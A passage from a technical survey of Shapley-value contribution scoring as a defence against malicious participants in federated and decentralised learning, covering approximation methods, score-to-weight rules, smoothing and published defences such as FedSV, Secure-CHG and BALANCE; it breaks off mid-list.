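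Under symmetry, two updates that have the same effect on every coalition get the same score, so a node cannot favour neighbours it knows. But this also means a copied update gets the same score as the original.

The null-player axiom gives a score of zero to an update that changes no coalition's value. A free-rider's update of zeros meets this condition only if the node averages with fixed weights. Suppose an honest update has a value of 6 alone and a free-rider sends zeros. If the members of each coalition split the full weight between them, adding the free-rider halves the honest update, and the pair has a value of about 3. The honest update then scores 4.5 and the free-rider −1.5. If each update instead has a fixed weight of one half, whether or not the other is present, the honest update scores 3 and the free-rider exactly 0.

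Linearity lets a designer score several qualities separately and lets Kuznetsov and Wang add up scores from successive rounds. A defender can also use it within a round. The model evaluations that produce the overall loss also produce the loss on each class, so a node can compute a separate score for each class with almost no extra computation. An update that improves the average but ruins performance on one class then stands out, provided the validation data contain enough examples of that class.

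### The cost of exact scores

The original approach to valuing data measures a coalition's utility by the performance of a model trained from scratch on that coalition's data alone. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) gives the number of retrainings for ten clients as 10!, or 3,628,800. That figure counts the orders in which clients can join, but many orders pass through the same coalitions, of which there are only $2^{10}=1{,}024$, including the empty one. Even so, every neighbour, including those under suspicion, would have to take part in hundreds of extra training runs.

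Re-averaging avoids all of this. The node keeps the updates from one round and combines them in different ways, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) do in *GTG-Shapley*:

$$\theta_S=\theta+\sum_{i\in S}\frac{n_i}{\sum_{j\in S}n_j}\,\Delta_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the update from participant $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of training examples that participant holds. The node evaluates each $\theta_S$ on its validation data and subtracts the result for $\theta$. According to *TRIP-Shapley* (2025), other methods replay the stored updates of a whole training run.

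Retraining measures what the members of a coalition would have achieved by themselves from the start. Re-averaging measures how this round's updates affect this round's model, and doesn't account for the different updates honest nodes would have sent if an attacker had been absent in earlier rounds. A node deciding what to average now needs the re-averaging score, but payment for the whole of training should arguably be based on retraining.

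Once retraining is eliminated, testing the combined models takes nearly all the remaining time. Liu and colleagues found that it took about 98.5 per cent of the time on the MNIST digits with ten participants. The number of tests doubles with each extra update. If one test takes ten milliseconds, exact scores take 10 seconds for 10 neighbours, 5.5 minutes for 15, 2.9 hours for 20 and 124 days for 30. A node with ten neighbours and a small model therefore needs no approximation, which is an advantage of sparse networks over a server with hundreds of clients. Larger models reduce the number of neighbours a node can score exactly, because each test takes longer.

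No general method avoids the exponential computation. Chan, Kuang and Xue (2025) summarise the known results in *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games*. Computing the exact Shapley value is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Approximating it is also hard. In weighted voting games, even deciding whether a player's value is zero is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to guarantee a score within a fixed percentage of the true one for every game.

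Random sampling can guarantee a limit on the absolute error, such as half a point, but it cannot make the error extremely small with a reasonable number of evaluations. These are worst-case results, and real updates usually interact more simply than arbitrary games allow. The results still matter for free-riders, whose scores are near zero, because an error of half a point may be larger than the score itself.

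### Sampling joining orders

The simplest approximation is Monte Carlo sampling. The node draws $m$ random orders, adds the updates one at a time in each order, and averages each update's marginal contributions. Kuznetsov and Wang estimate that sampling methods need about $n\log^2 n$ model evaluations.

To decide how many orders to draw, a node chooses an error $\varepsilon$ and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2025), in *FedSV*, a defence that scores clients every round, derive the requirement from Chebyshev's inequality:

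$$m\ge\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f_i(\pi)]}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $f_i(\pi)$ is the marginal contribution of update $i$ in a random order $\pi$. For the malicious update in the example, the variance is 0.81, so keeping the error below half a point with 95 per cent probability requires sampling 65 orders. Sampling is unnecessary in the example, which has only six orders, but the required sample size depends on the number of updates only through the variance. With 20 updates and the same variance, 65 orders require 1,300 evaluations instead of more than a million. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of orders required.

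This bound covers one update at a time. Hoeffding's inequality can cover all $n$ at once if the node knows the range $r$ within which each update's marginal contributions fall:

$$m\ge\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

For 20 updates, 54 orders are enough when the range is 2 points, but 1,337 are needed when it is 10 points. An attacker whose update is harmless in some coalitions and very damaging in others can therefore make accurate scoring require much more computation.

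Two refinements cut the variance without changing the average. The first is to use each random order together with its reverse. An update that joins late in one order joins early in the other, and since updates usually matter less the later they join, a low contribution tends to go with a high one. If $Y$ is the average over such a pair,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathrm{Var}[f_i(\pi)]+\mathrm{Cov}[f_i(\pi),f_i(\pi')]\bigr)$$

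where $\pi'$ is the reverse of $\pi$. A negative covariance reduces the variance. In the example, the malicious update's contributions are −3 and −5 in the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse, −4 and −5 in the next pair, and −3 and −5 in the last. The pair averages are −4, −4.5 and −4, with a variance of 0.056, against 0.40 for the average of two independent orders. By the same Chebyshev bound, five pairs now do the work of 65 single orders. The gain disappears if an update contributes the same amount wherever it joins, but then there is little variance to remove.

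Stratified sampling goes further by drawing the same number of orders with update $i$ in first place, in second place and so on. This removes the variance caused by chance differences in how often $i$ takes each position, leaving only the variance within positions. In the example, the variance per order falls from 0.81 to 0.083. The variance within a position cannot exceed a quarter of the squared range there, so $m\ge r_{\max}^2/(4\delta\varepsilon^2)$ orders are enough, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest range at any position. Otmani and colleagues give a bound that is larger by a factor of $n$, but their own variance formula does not require the extra factor. A node can stratify for every update at once by using all $n$ rotations of each random order, because together they put every update in every position exactly once.

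A node that computes scores for its own use can draw the random orders itself. If several nodes must agree on shared scores, one of them could choose orders that favour an ally. Chan and colleagues study a protocol in which each participant commits to a secret random order, all participants then reveal theirs, and the final order combines them. If everyone reveals, one honest participant is enough to make the final order random. But an attacker can wait to see the other orders and refuse to reveal its own if it dislikes the outcome. The others notice each refusal, so if an attacker can refuse only a limited number of times, averaging over more orders reduces the damage. The guarantee assumes that no participant lowers a coalition's value. A malicious update does lower it, so the guarantee does not carry over directly to a network under attack.

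### Stopping early: GTG-Shapley

Much of the work in sampling goes into evaluations that barely change the scores. GTG-Shapley, short for Guided Truncation Gradient Shapley, tries to skip them. In each round it works as follows:

1. Measure the old model and the new one with all updates included. If the difference is below a threshold, give every participant zero for the round.
2. Otherwise, draw an order in which the participants take turns in the first few places and fall randomly into the rest. The early places need this care because the largest marginal contributions occur there.
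3. Add the updates one by one. Once the value of the coalition is within a second threshold of the final value, stop and give the remaining participants zero for this order.
4. Average the contributions over the orders drawn so far, and continue until the scores have changed by less than 5 per cent on average compared with each of the last ten orders.

Liu and colleagues tested it with ten participants on MNIST under five arrangements of the data, some with wrong labels or noisy images. It was the fastest method in all five, and 7.4 times faster than the next fastest when participants had similar data. Its scores stayed within 0.01 of those from full retraining on every error measure, except when participants specialised in different digits.

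None of those participants was trying to do harm, but truncation is risky when a participant is malicious. It assumes that once a coalition's value is close to the final value, the remaining updates contribute little, but large positive and negative contributions can cancel. With a threshold of 1.5 points in the three-update example, the algorithm stops whenever update 1 or update 2 joins first, because a value of 6 or 4 is close enough to the final 5. Update 3 then gets zero in four of the six orders, and its score shrinks from −4.17 to −1.67.

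The check between rounds is worse, because an attack that almost exactly cancels the honest gains hardly changes the model's performance, so the attacker scores zero along with everyone else. A defender should therefore skip a round only if each update also has little effect on its own, and checking this takes $n$ extra evaluations.

### Sampling coalitions instead of orders

Owen sampling replaces joining orders with a probability $q$. Each update other than $i$ enters the coalition independently with probability $q$, and $e_i(q)$ is the average marginal contribution of $i$ to such a coalition. The Shapley value is the average of this quantity over all values of $q$:

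$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 e_i(q)\,dq$$

For the malicious update in the example, $e_3(q)=-5+q+q^2$, and the integral is −25/6, as before. The other two scores are values of the same polynomial. At $q=1$ every other update is present, which gives the leave-one-out score of −3. At $q=1/2$ all coalitions are equally likely, which gives the Banzhaf value of −4.25.

In practice a node picks $Q$ values of $q$, draws several coalitions at each, and averages the difference that update $i$ makes. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues, 2025) uses the values $1/Q, 2/Q,\dots,1$, with $Q=2$ in its experiments. This estimate converges to the Shapley value as the numbers of values and draws both grow, but using only two values can leave a noticeable bias. For the malicious update, values of 1/2 and 1 give −3.63 however many coalitions the node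 draws. Values of 1/4 and 3/4 would give −4.19, almost the exact Shapley value, with the same amount of computation.

KhademSohi and colleagues compared valuation methods by final model accuracy across 30 combinations of dataset and heterogeneity. All the methods had the same evaluation budget and the same rules for choosing and weighting clients. Owen sampling with early stopping came first in 28 combinations. Its lead over ordinary order sampling was less than one percentage point in 21 of those and 4.15 points at most. A version of GTG-Shapley with truncation but no guided orders did worse than ordinary sampling in 29 of the 30. The study did not compare any of the estimates with exact Shapley values, so it is evidence that Owen sampling helps training but only indirect evidence that its scores are more accurate.

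Estimating the Banzhaf value takes even less computation. Wang and Jia draw coalitions by including each contributor with probability one half, then subtract the average value of the coalitions without $i$ from the average value of those with $i$. With all eight coalitions in the example, those containing update 3 average 0.25 and the rest average 4.5, which gives −4.25 again. Because every evaluation counts towards every update's score, the number of evaluations needed to keep all errors below $\varepsilon$ is of order $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$, a factor of $n$ fewer than if the node sampled separately for each update. Wang and Jia proved that no way of choosing coalitions allows the same subtraction for the Shapley value.

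A regression can also reuse evaluations. In *Federated Learning within Global Energy Budget over Heterogeneous Edge Accelerators* (2025), the server measures $3n$ coalitions each round for $n$ clients, including each client alone. It then finds the scores whose sums best match the measured values, using weighted least squares. A coalition of size $s<n$ has the weight

$$w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

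With ten clients, the fit gives a coalition of one or nine 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The method needs 30 evaluations instead of 1,024. The fit is inaccurate where clients interact in ways that don't show up in the sampled coalitions.

### Grouping similar updates

All these methods still treat every update as a separate player. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Heroes*, proposed scoring groups of similar clients first and dividing each group's score afterwards. Their method has four steps:

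1. Multiply each client's gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses millions of numbers to about a thousand while roughly preserving the distances between gradients.
2. Sort the clients into about $\sqrt{n}$ groups whose compressed gradients are close together.
3. Treat each group as one player and estimate its Shapley value from 50 random orders, measuring the validation loss for each coalition of groups.
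4. Divide each group's value among its members according to how well their gradients align with the gradient on the validation data. A client whose gradient points the wrong way gets nothing.

The first test had 16 clients and the CIFAR-10 images, few enough clients for Cheng and colleagues to compute exact values.

| Method, 16 clients | Rank correlation with exact values | Mean error | Seconds |
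|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1.000 | 0 | 18,500 |
| Grouped scoring | 0.985 | 0.012 | 0.5 |
| GTG-Shapley | 0.810 | 0.115 | 12.4 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.355 | 0.310 | 0.55 |

With 100 clients and chest X-rays, grouped scoring took 14.2 seconds, compared with 19,200 seconds for truncated sampling with 10,000 orders. With 1,000 clients predicting words in Stack Overflow posts, grouped scoring took 25.5 seconds and truncated sampling took 24,000. The reported rank correlations were 0.965 and 0.941, but exact values are infeasible to compute at those sizes, so the result for 16 clients is the most reliable.

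Run time on CIFAR-10 fell 37,000-fold, but grouping cuts the number of coalitions only 4,096-fold, from 65,536 for 16 clients to 16 for four groups. Some of the speed-up must therefore come from how the two methods were implemented. With so few groups, a node with 16 neighbours could compute the group values exactly instead of sampling in step 3.

The last step can penalise an honest client when it shares a group with a malicious one. If the group has a value of −2 and only the honest member aligns with the validation gradient, the formulas in the main method give the honest member the whole −2 and the attacker zero. A designer who adopts the method should either set negative group values to zero before dividing them or score the members of such a group individually.

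### A shortcut for fixed weights

If each update has a fixed weight, a node can approximate every Shapley value without testing any coalition. Let $a_k$ be the weight of update $k$. When the node leaves an update out, that weight stays with its own model, so a coalition produces

$$\theta_S=\theta+\sum_{k\in S}a_k\Delta_k$$

If neighbours send whole models, $\Delta_k$ is the difference between neighbour $k$'s model and the node's own. Take the utility to be the fall in validation loss, $v(S)=F_0(\theta)-F_0(\theta_S)$. For small steps the loss is nearly a straight line, and

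$$v(S)\approx\sum_{k\in S}b_k,\qquad b_k=-a_k\,\nabla F_0(\theta)^\top\Delta_k$$

Update $k$ now adds $b_k$ to every coalition it joins. Averaging this contribution over any set of orders or coalitions gives $b_k$, so the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out score all equal $b_k$. The node computes one gradient on its validation data, then one dot product per neighbour.

This first-order score ignores overlap, so two copies of the same update each get full credit. Cheng and colleagues object that it makes the Shapley value pointless, since there are no interactions left to share out. Adding the curvature of the loss restores the interactions between pairs. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $F_0$, and let $c_{jk}=a_ja_k\,\Delta_j^\top H\Delta_k$, which is the same for $jk$ as for $kj$. Then

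$$v(S)\approx\sum_{k\in S}b_k-\frac12\sum_{j\in S}\sum_{k\in S}c_{jk}$$

When update $k$ joins $S$, it adds its own terms, $b_k-\frac12c_{kk}$, and subtracts $c_{jk}$ for each $j$ already there. Each $j$ comes before $k$ in half of all orders, so on average half of each $c_{jk}$ counts:

$$\phi_k=b_k-\frac12\sum_{j\in N}c_{jk}$$

Two similar updates have a large positive $c_{jk}$ where the loss curves upwards, and each update's score includes half of the loss from their overlap. The node can compute all $n$ scores from the product of $H$ and the weighted sum of all the updates, without calculating each pair separately.

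The pairwise formula is exact when no interaction involves more than two updates. In the three-update example, the single and paired values imply $c_{12}=2$, $c_{13}=-1$ and $c_{23}=0$, which give scores of 5.5, 3 and −4.5. These sum to 4, one point less than the true total. The missing point comes from an interaction among all three updates, which the exact Shapley value splits equally among them.

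*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) derived both formulas for individual training examples and tested them on the language model GPT-2. The first-order version generally estimated the change in loss from one training step to within 10 per cent, and the second-order version to within 4 per cent. Computing first-order scores added almost nothing to training time, while computing second-order scores roughly doubled it.

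In *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scale all client updates to the same length, then give each whole update a first-order score. They report that this reduces aggregation overhead by a factor of up to 450 compared with Shapley-based methods, with similar or better robustness in most of their tests with noisy labels and gradients.

The straight-line approximation fails when steps are long, and an attacker can make its update as long as it likes. Suppose the loss is $x^2/2$ and the node's model is at $x=1$. At full weight, an update of −1 reaches the minimum and lowers the loss by 0.5, while an update of −3 overshoots to −2 and raises the loss by 1.5. The first-order scores are 1 and 3, so the harmful update scores higher. The second-order formula gives the correct scores of 0.5 and −1.5 because this loss is quadratic. Scaling updates to the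 same length makes the two first-order scores equal, which helps only if the node also limits the length of the updates it averages. In a decentralised network, steps may be long even without an attack, since neighbours' models can drift apart over several rounds.

The derivation also requires the node to add up the updates with fixed weights. It fails if the node divides the weight among the coalition's members, because each added member reduces the others' shares. It also fails if the node aggregates by median or trimmed mean. Accuracy cannot replace the loss, because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

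The training algorithm can also make the scores inaccurate. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients, so the final step is no longer a plain sum of contributions. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that scores derived for ordinary gradient descent had a correlation of only about 0.11 with the true contributions under Adam. In another test, the correlation was 0.74, compared with more than 0.99 for a version corrected for Adam.

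Whether a node can use the shortcut to score its neighbours depends on where Adam runs. If the neighbours use Adam for local training and the node averages their finished updates, the sum is still linear and the shortcut applies. If the node passes the combined update through Adam before changing its own model, it needs the corrected version or has to measure the coalitions directly.

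## Turning scores into aggregation weights

After a node scores its neighbours, it converts the scores into aggregation weights. The conversion rule determines whether a harmful update keeps any influence and how quickly a neighbour that turns malicious loses the influence it has built up.

### Four conversion rules

The simplest rule sets negative scores to zero and divides the weight in proportion to the rest:

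$$w_i=\frac{\max(0,\phi_i)}{\sum_k\max(0,\phi_k)}$$

The three updates in the worked example had Shapley values of 35/6, 20/6 and −25/6. The positive values sum to 55/6, so the weights are 7/11, 4/11 and 0. A node normally reserves a share $a_{ii}$ of the average for its own model, so neighbour $j$'s aggregation weight is $a_{ij}=(1-a_{ii})w_j$. If the node reserves half for its own model, the neighbours' weights are 7/22, 4/22 and 0. If every score is zero or below, the node keeps its own model for that round.

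Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves these weights unchanged, so the rule needs no tuning. This becomes a weakness late in training, when all the scores are close to zero. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01 produce weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, even though sampling error alone could explain the differences.

A softmax avoids the sharp cut at zero by using exponentials:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\phi_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\phi_k/\tau}}$$

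The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the scores affect the weights. A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring update, and a high one makes the aggregation close to a plain average. An exponential is never zero, so a malicious update always keeps some weight.

| Rule | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, negatives set to zero | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
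| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00004 |
| Softmax, temperature 5 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Softmax, temperature 10 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Threshold at zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two groups | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The right temperature depends on the units of the scores. If the node records accuracy as a fraction instead of in percentage points, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, almost a plain average. The weights also move gradually towards a plain average as scores shrink during training, so a fixed temperature offers the least protection near the end. For their defence, FedSV, Otmani and colleagues reject softmax selection because it does not separate honest clients from malicious ones and needs many rounds to select well.

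A threshold rule keeps every update that scores above a cut-off and averages them, either equally or weighted by the amount of data each node trained on. Behera and Chakraborty use such a rule, keeping only the neighbours whose models reach a set accuracy. Equal weights make fuller use of honest nodes' data than proportional weights do, but they give an attacker that scores just above the cut-off as much weight as an honest node.

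Clustering finds the cut-off from the scores. The node sorts the scores, tries every split of the list into two groups, and chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared distances between each score and its group's mean. It then keeps the updates in the higher-scoring group. In the example, the sum is 54.2 with all three scores together, 28.1 with update 1 on its own and 3.1 with update 3 on its own, so the node rejects update 3.

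Any set of unequal scores can be split into two groups, even when the neighbours are all honest or all malicious. Four honest neighbours with scores of 4, 5, 6 and 7 form the groups 4–5 and 6–7, and the node discards half of its good updates. If all the neighbours are malicious and score −1, −5 and −6, the node keeps the update that scored −1. Also requiring a positive score prevents the node from keeping that malicious update, but not from discarding the honest ones.

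Whichever rule it uses, the node should run one more validation test to check that the mixture improves on its own model before adopting it. The scores come from equal averages of the updates, so the node has never evaluated a mixture weighted 7/11 and 4/11.

### Smoothing, and what it costs

Scores from a single round are noisy, particularly when the validation set is small. A node can steady them by keeping a running average for each neighbour:

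$$r_i^t=a\,r_i^{t-1}+(1-a)\,s_i^t$$

Here $s_i^t$ is neighbour $i$'s score in round $t$, and the memory $a$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to past rounds. If the noise is independent from round to round, smoothing multiplies its standard deviation by $\sqrt{(1-a)/(1+a)}$. The standard deviation falls to 23 per cent of its original value when $a = 0.9$ and to 58 per cent when $a = 0.5$.

The price is a slow reaction to betrayal. Suppose a neighbour has earned $s$ per round for long enough that its running average is $s$. It then begins an attack that earns $-s$ per round. After $k$ rounds of attack its average is

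$$r=a^k s-(1-a^k)s=s\,(2a^k-1)$$

The attacker's average falls to zero or below once $a^k\le 1/2$, which takes seven rounds with a memory of $a=0.9$ and one round with $a=0.5$. At $a=0.9$, the attacker still has 80 per cent of its old average in the first round of the attack, and it keeps some weight under the proportional rule for six rounds.

An attacker keeps its credit for longer if its attacks are milder. If each round of attack earns $-cs$, the average after $k$ rounds is $s\,[(1+c)a^k-c]$. An attack ten times as strong as the honest contribution ($c=10$) brings the average below zero in one round, even with a memory of $a=0.9$, while an attack a tenth as strong ($c=0.1$) takes 23 rounds.

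| Memory | Noise that remains | Rounds to lose all credit, $c=1$ | Rounds to lose all credit, $c=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 23% | 7 | 23 |

An attacker can also alternate between honest work and sabotage. At a memory of 0.9, the score of a neighbour that attacks in one round out of ten never falls to zero if each attack does less than about 5.5 times as much harm as an honest round does good. Such a neighbour is still useful by the node's own measure, because the nine good rounds outweigh the bad one. The danger is damage that the utility function does not detect, such as a backdoor.

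Smoothing also delays the weight that honest nodes gain. With a memory of 0.9, a newcomer that starts at zero has only 52 per cent of the average it should have after seven rounds, and a neighbour that recovers from a fault regains its weight just as slowly.

One remedy is to compute the weight from the current score or the running average, whichever is lower. A neighbour's weight then rises slowly but drops to zero as soon as its score turns negative. But an honest neighbour also loses its influence for a round whenever noise pushes its score below zero, which happens most often to neighbours with unusual data.

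### Tests with a central server

The most detailed experiments with these rules use a server to score all the clients. In FedSV, the server estimates every client's Shapley value each round by sampling the orders in which clients join and testing the combined models on its own test data. It then updates a running average of each client's scores, giving the new score a weight of 0.7. If the old average keeps the other 0.3, a single round that reverses a client's score takes the client's average below zero, so FedSV reacts quickly but loses most of the benefit of smoothing.

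The server then clusters the averages and combines the models of the higher group, weighted by how much data each client has. To avoid splitting a group of honest clients, Otmani and colleagues add a penalty $\lambda$ and accept the split only if

$$C_{\text{low}}+C_{\text{high}}\le N\sigma^2-\lambda$$

The two terms on the left are the sums of squared distances within the groups, and $N\sigma^2$ is the same sum with all $N$ clients in a single group. In the experiments $\lambda$ is zero, and any sensible split of unequal scores lowers the sum, so the server excludes some clients in every round, whether or not there is an attack.

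Elsewhere in the paper the penalty is a fraction of $N\sigma^2$, which does not depend on the units of the scores, but the fraction has to be large. Splitting a group of evenly spread scores in half removes about 75 per cent of the within-group sum, so a smaller fraction would still divide honest clients. The published pseudocode also maximises the within-group sum, although the objective requires minimising it.

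Otmani and colleagues tested FedSV on MNIST with 20 clients, of which 4 to 10 were malicious. Each client had images of only three digits. The malicious clients reversed the sign of their model's parameters, which ruins the model without changing the parameters' magnitudes. They ran each setting 20 times, for 100 rounds each time. They compared FedSV with methods including the median, the trimmed mean and two versions of MultiKrum, one that knew the number of attackers and one that assumed half the clients were malicious.

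With 40 per cent of clients malicious, FedSV and the informed MultiKrum both reached about the same loss as training without an attack. At 50 per cent, both versions of MultiKrum failed to improve the model, the median's loss fell and then rose again, and only FedSV converged. FedSV succeeded in every run, where success meant reaching at least 80 per cent of the accuracy achieved without an attack.

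The uninformed MultiKrum did worse with 20 per cent of clients malicious than with 40. At 20 per cent, the attackers held half of the images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The few honest clients with those digits looked like outliers, so MultiKrum never selected them and the model did not learn the three classes. FedSV avoided this problem because its test data covered all ten digits.

The main reason for caution is that the server apparently scored clients on the same images used to measure its success. The experiment split MNIST into 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, with no separate validation set. Sign-flipping is also a crude attack. Otmani and colleagues report similar results for random noise and backdoors but give no figures, and the backdoor result would be surprising for a score based on clean test data.

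*Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a system that needs no validation data. Each client sends its update, the gradient of its model's last layer, and its training loss, called hardness. The server multiplies each client's gradient by its loss and values a coalition by how close its average product is to the average over all clients. This utility is quadratic, so the server can compute Shapley values with an exact formula, without testing coalitions. The idea is that attackers keep a high loss because their false labels conflict with what the other clients are learning.

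The server turns the scores into weights in four steps:

1. Replace each score $C$ with $\ln(1+\max(C,\epsilon))$, where $\epsilon$ is tiny. This compresses very high scores and turns negative ones into almost zero.
2. Subtract about 99 per cent of the smallest result from all of them, set any client below half of the new mean to zero, and rescale the rest to sum to one. This gives the current weight $w_k$.
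3. Update each client's reputation $T_k$ as a running average of its current weights, with a memory of 0.9.
4. Compute $w_k+\lambda(T_k-\bar T)$, where $\bar T$ is the average reputation and $\lambda$ here sets how much reputation counts. Set negative results to zero and rescale again.

For the scores in the three-update example, the first two steps give weights of 0.57, 0.43 and 0. The second step is harsh when nobody is attacking. If three honest clients have values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 after the first step, the subtraction leaves 0.01, 0.11 and 0.21. The first client then gets almost no weight, and the third gets almost twice as much as the second.

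The fourth step lets a trusted client keep influence after it turns malicious. With ten clients, the average reputation is 0.1. If a client with a reputation of 0.2 starts attacking and scores zero every round from then on, its reputation stays above that average for six rounds, and it has a positive weight in each. Che and colleagues describe an attacker that builds trust and attacks late, but they report no test against one.

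Early in training, the Secure-CHG server rejects updates that point away from the average, then applies an existing filter, FL-Defender, to the last-layer gradients and rejects the lowest-scoring quarter. Once progress slows, it switches these filters off and relies on contribution scores. Che and colleagues argue that the filters stop working at that point because all updates become small and similar. This argument is only partly convincing, since Krum ranks updates by distance, and shrinking all the distances equally would not change its choice. For the filters to fail, the attacker's updates must also stay within the ordinary variation between honest updates, which the analysis assumes.

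The switch itself may be open to attack. A single round in which the loss improves by less than half its recent average turns the filters off, and they return only if the loss rises by more than 0.1.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and ten clients, two of which labelled dogs as cats. The figures are percentages, averaged over rounds 21 to 50.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on dogs | Overall accuracy |
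|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.12 | 19.52 | 60.45 |
| Median | 34.82 | 28.03 | 60.45 |
| MultiKrum | 41.97 | 27.56 | 61.14 |
| Filters alone | 33.06 | 35.79 | 61.29 |
| Contribution scores alone | 67.31 | 0.01 | 52.62 |
| Filters and scores (Secure-CHG) | 18.84 | 49.87 | 60.50 |
| Krum and scores | 20.82 | 48.20 | 61.25 |

Contribution scores alone performed worse than no defence. Che and colleagues explain that, without the early filters, the attackers took over the first rounds and accumulated high scores. This can happen because the utility compares clients with an average that includes the attackers. The server also has to accept the loss that each client reports, and an attacker could report a low one. The result is therefore evidence against scores computed without trusted data, but it is less relevant to scores that a node measures on its own examples.

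Combining the scores with a filter helped a great deal on CIFAR-10, but elsewhere the result depended on the filter. On images of steel defects, Secure-CHG lowered the attack's success rate from 40.83 to 24.88 per cent, while Krum with the same scores raised it to 53.89. In a separate test that used a small pixel pattern as a backdoor trigger, Secure-CHG lowered the success rate from 23.43 to 9.38 per cent.

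A server can try to repair harmful updates instead of discarding them. *Malicious or Benign?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HadAGG, which uses cosine similarity and Shapley values to sort updates into benign, malicious, and unusual but benign. Its utility function combines loss and accuracy, so that an honest client with rare data can score well even if its update points in an unusual direction. The server corrects malicious updates by gradient projection and includes them in a weighted average. Zhang and colleagues report that HadAGG outperforms existing robust methods under several attacks.

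Gradient projection usually removes the part of an update that opposes a trusted direction. If the trusted direction is (1, 0) and an attacker sends (−3, 2), the corrected update is (0, 2). The attacker still controls every component perpendicular to the trusted direction, and a model with millions of parameters has plenty of these in which to encode a backdoor. Rejecting the whole update is safer unless the sender is likely to be an honest node with faulty data.

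### When each node scores its own neighbours

FedSV, Secure-CHG and HadAGG all rely on a server with access to every update. Few methods apply Shapley values without one. In *ROSS* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), each node combines its own gradient with cross-gradients, which relate one node's model to another node's data. The algorithm uses Shapley values to cope with neighbours whose data are heterogeneous, noisy or poisoned. FORCE, published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2026, also addresses this subject.

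A score-to-weight rule is in some ways easier to apply at a node than at a server. A node with ten neighbours can compute exact scores, and it always has its own model, which no attacker has touched in the current round. If it rejects every neighbour's update, it can keep training alone, whereas a server with no acceptable updates has to skip the round.

A node has far less validation data than FedSV's server, so a single image may change its measured accuracy by more than a typical neighbour's contribution does.

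Clustering also works poorly in small neighbourhoods. In a ring, each node has two neighbours, and the best split always puts them in separate groups. The node therefore rejects one of them in every round unless their scores are identical. Making the penalty a fraction of the total variation does not prevent this, because the split removes all of the variation. A proportional rule or a threshold at zero works with any number of neighbours.

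Individual weights also change what the network learns. Fixed-weight schemes usually choose weights so that averaging preserves the mean of all the models, for example by having each pair of nodes give each other the same weight. Contribution scores break this symmetry. Suppose node A gives B a weight of 0.5, but B gives A only 0.1 and keeps 0.9 for itself. If A's model starts at 0 and B's at 1, repeated averaging brings both to 5/6 instead of 1/2. A node that receives more weight from others than it gives them gains influence over the whole network, which is useful if it has better data but dangerous if it has only learned to score well.

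Weights of zero can split the network. If nodes with cat images and nodes with dog images reject each other, they form two groups that no longer learn from each other, even though every node is honest. A designer who wants one shared model should run a test without attackers to check how often honest nodes reject each other, and lower the cut-off if they lose their connections.

### Serverless defences without game theory

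Several defences built for decentralised networks also use the node's own model or data as a reference, but without valuing coalitions. BALANCE, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, measures distance. After local training, node $i$ accepts neighbour $j$'s model only if

$$\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|\le \gamma\,e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\|\theta_i\|$$

Here $t$ is the current round, $T$ is the total number of rounds, and $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are settings. The permitted distance shrinks over time because honest models should grow more alike. The node averages the accepted models equally and mixes the result with its own model.

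The rule limits the damage however many attackers there are, because every accepted model lies within the permitted distance of the node's own, and so does their average. If the node gives its own model half the weight, its neighbours can move that model by at most half the permitted distance in one round. With $\gamma=0.3$ and $\kappa=1$, this limit falls from 15 per cent of the model's length at the start of training to 5.5 per cent at the end.

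That limit may still be loose late in training. If a round of local training changes the model by 1 per cent of its length, the neighbours can move it more than five times as far. Distance also does not show whether a change helps, so the limit admits harmful models that fall inside it and excludes useful ones that fall outside.

Fang and colleagues prove that BALANCE converges under attack for both strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, and non-convex ones, at the same rate as the best methods achieve without attackers. The proofs assume, among other things, smooth losses and bounded gradients. A node with $|N_i|$ neighbours and $d$ parameters per model needs only about $d\,|N_i|$ operations to check its neighbours' models. One set of experiments included attacker shares of up to 50 per cent, and another up to 80 per cent.

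DFL-Dual, from Sun and colleagues, is for neighbourhoods in which most members are malicious and data are highly heterogeneous. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The node reconstructs a dummy dataset for each neighbour. It starts from random images with random labels and adjusts the images until they would produce roughly the update that the neighbour sent.
2. It measures how far apart every two neighbours are, by adding the distance between their models to the distance between their dummy datasets.
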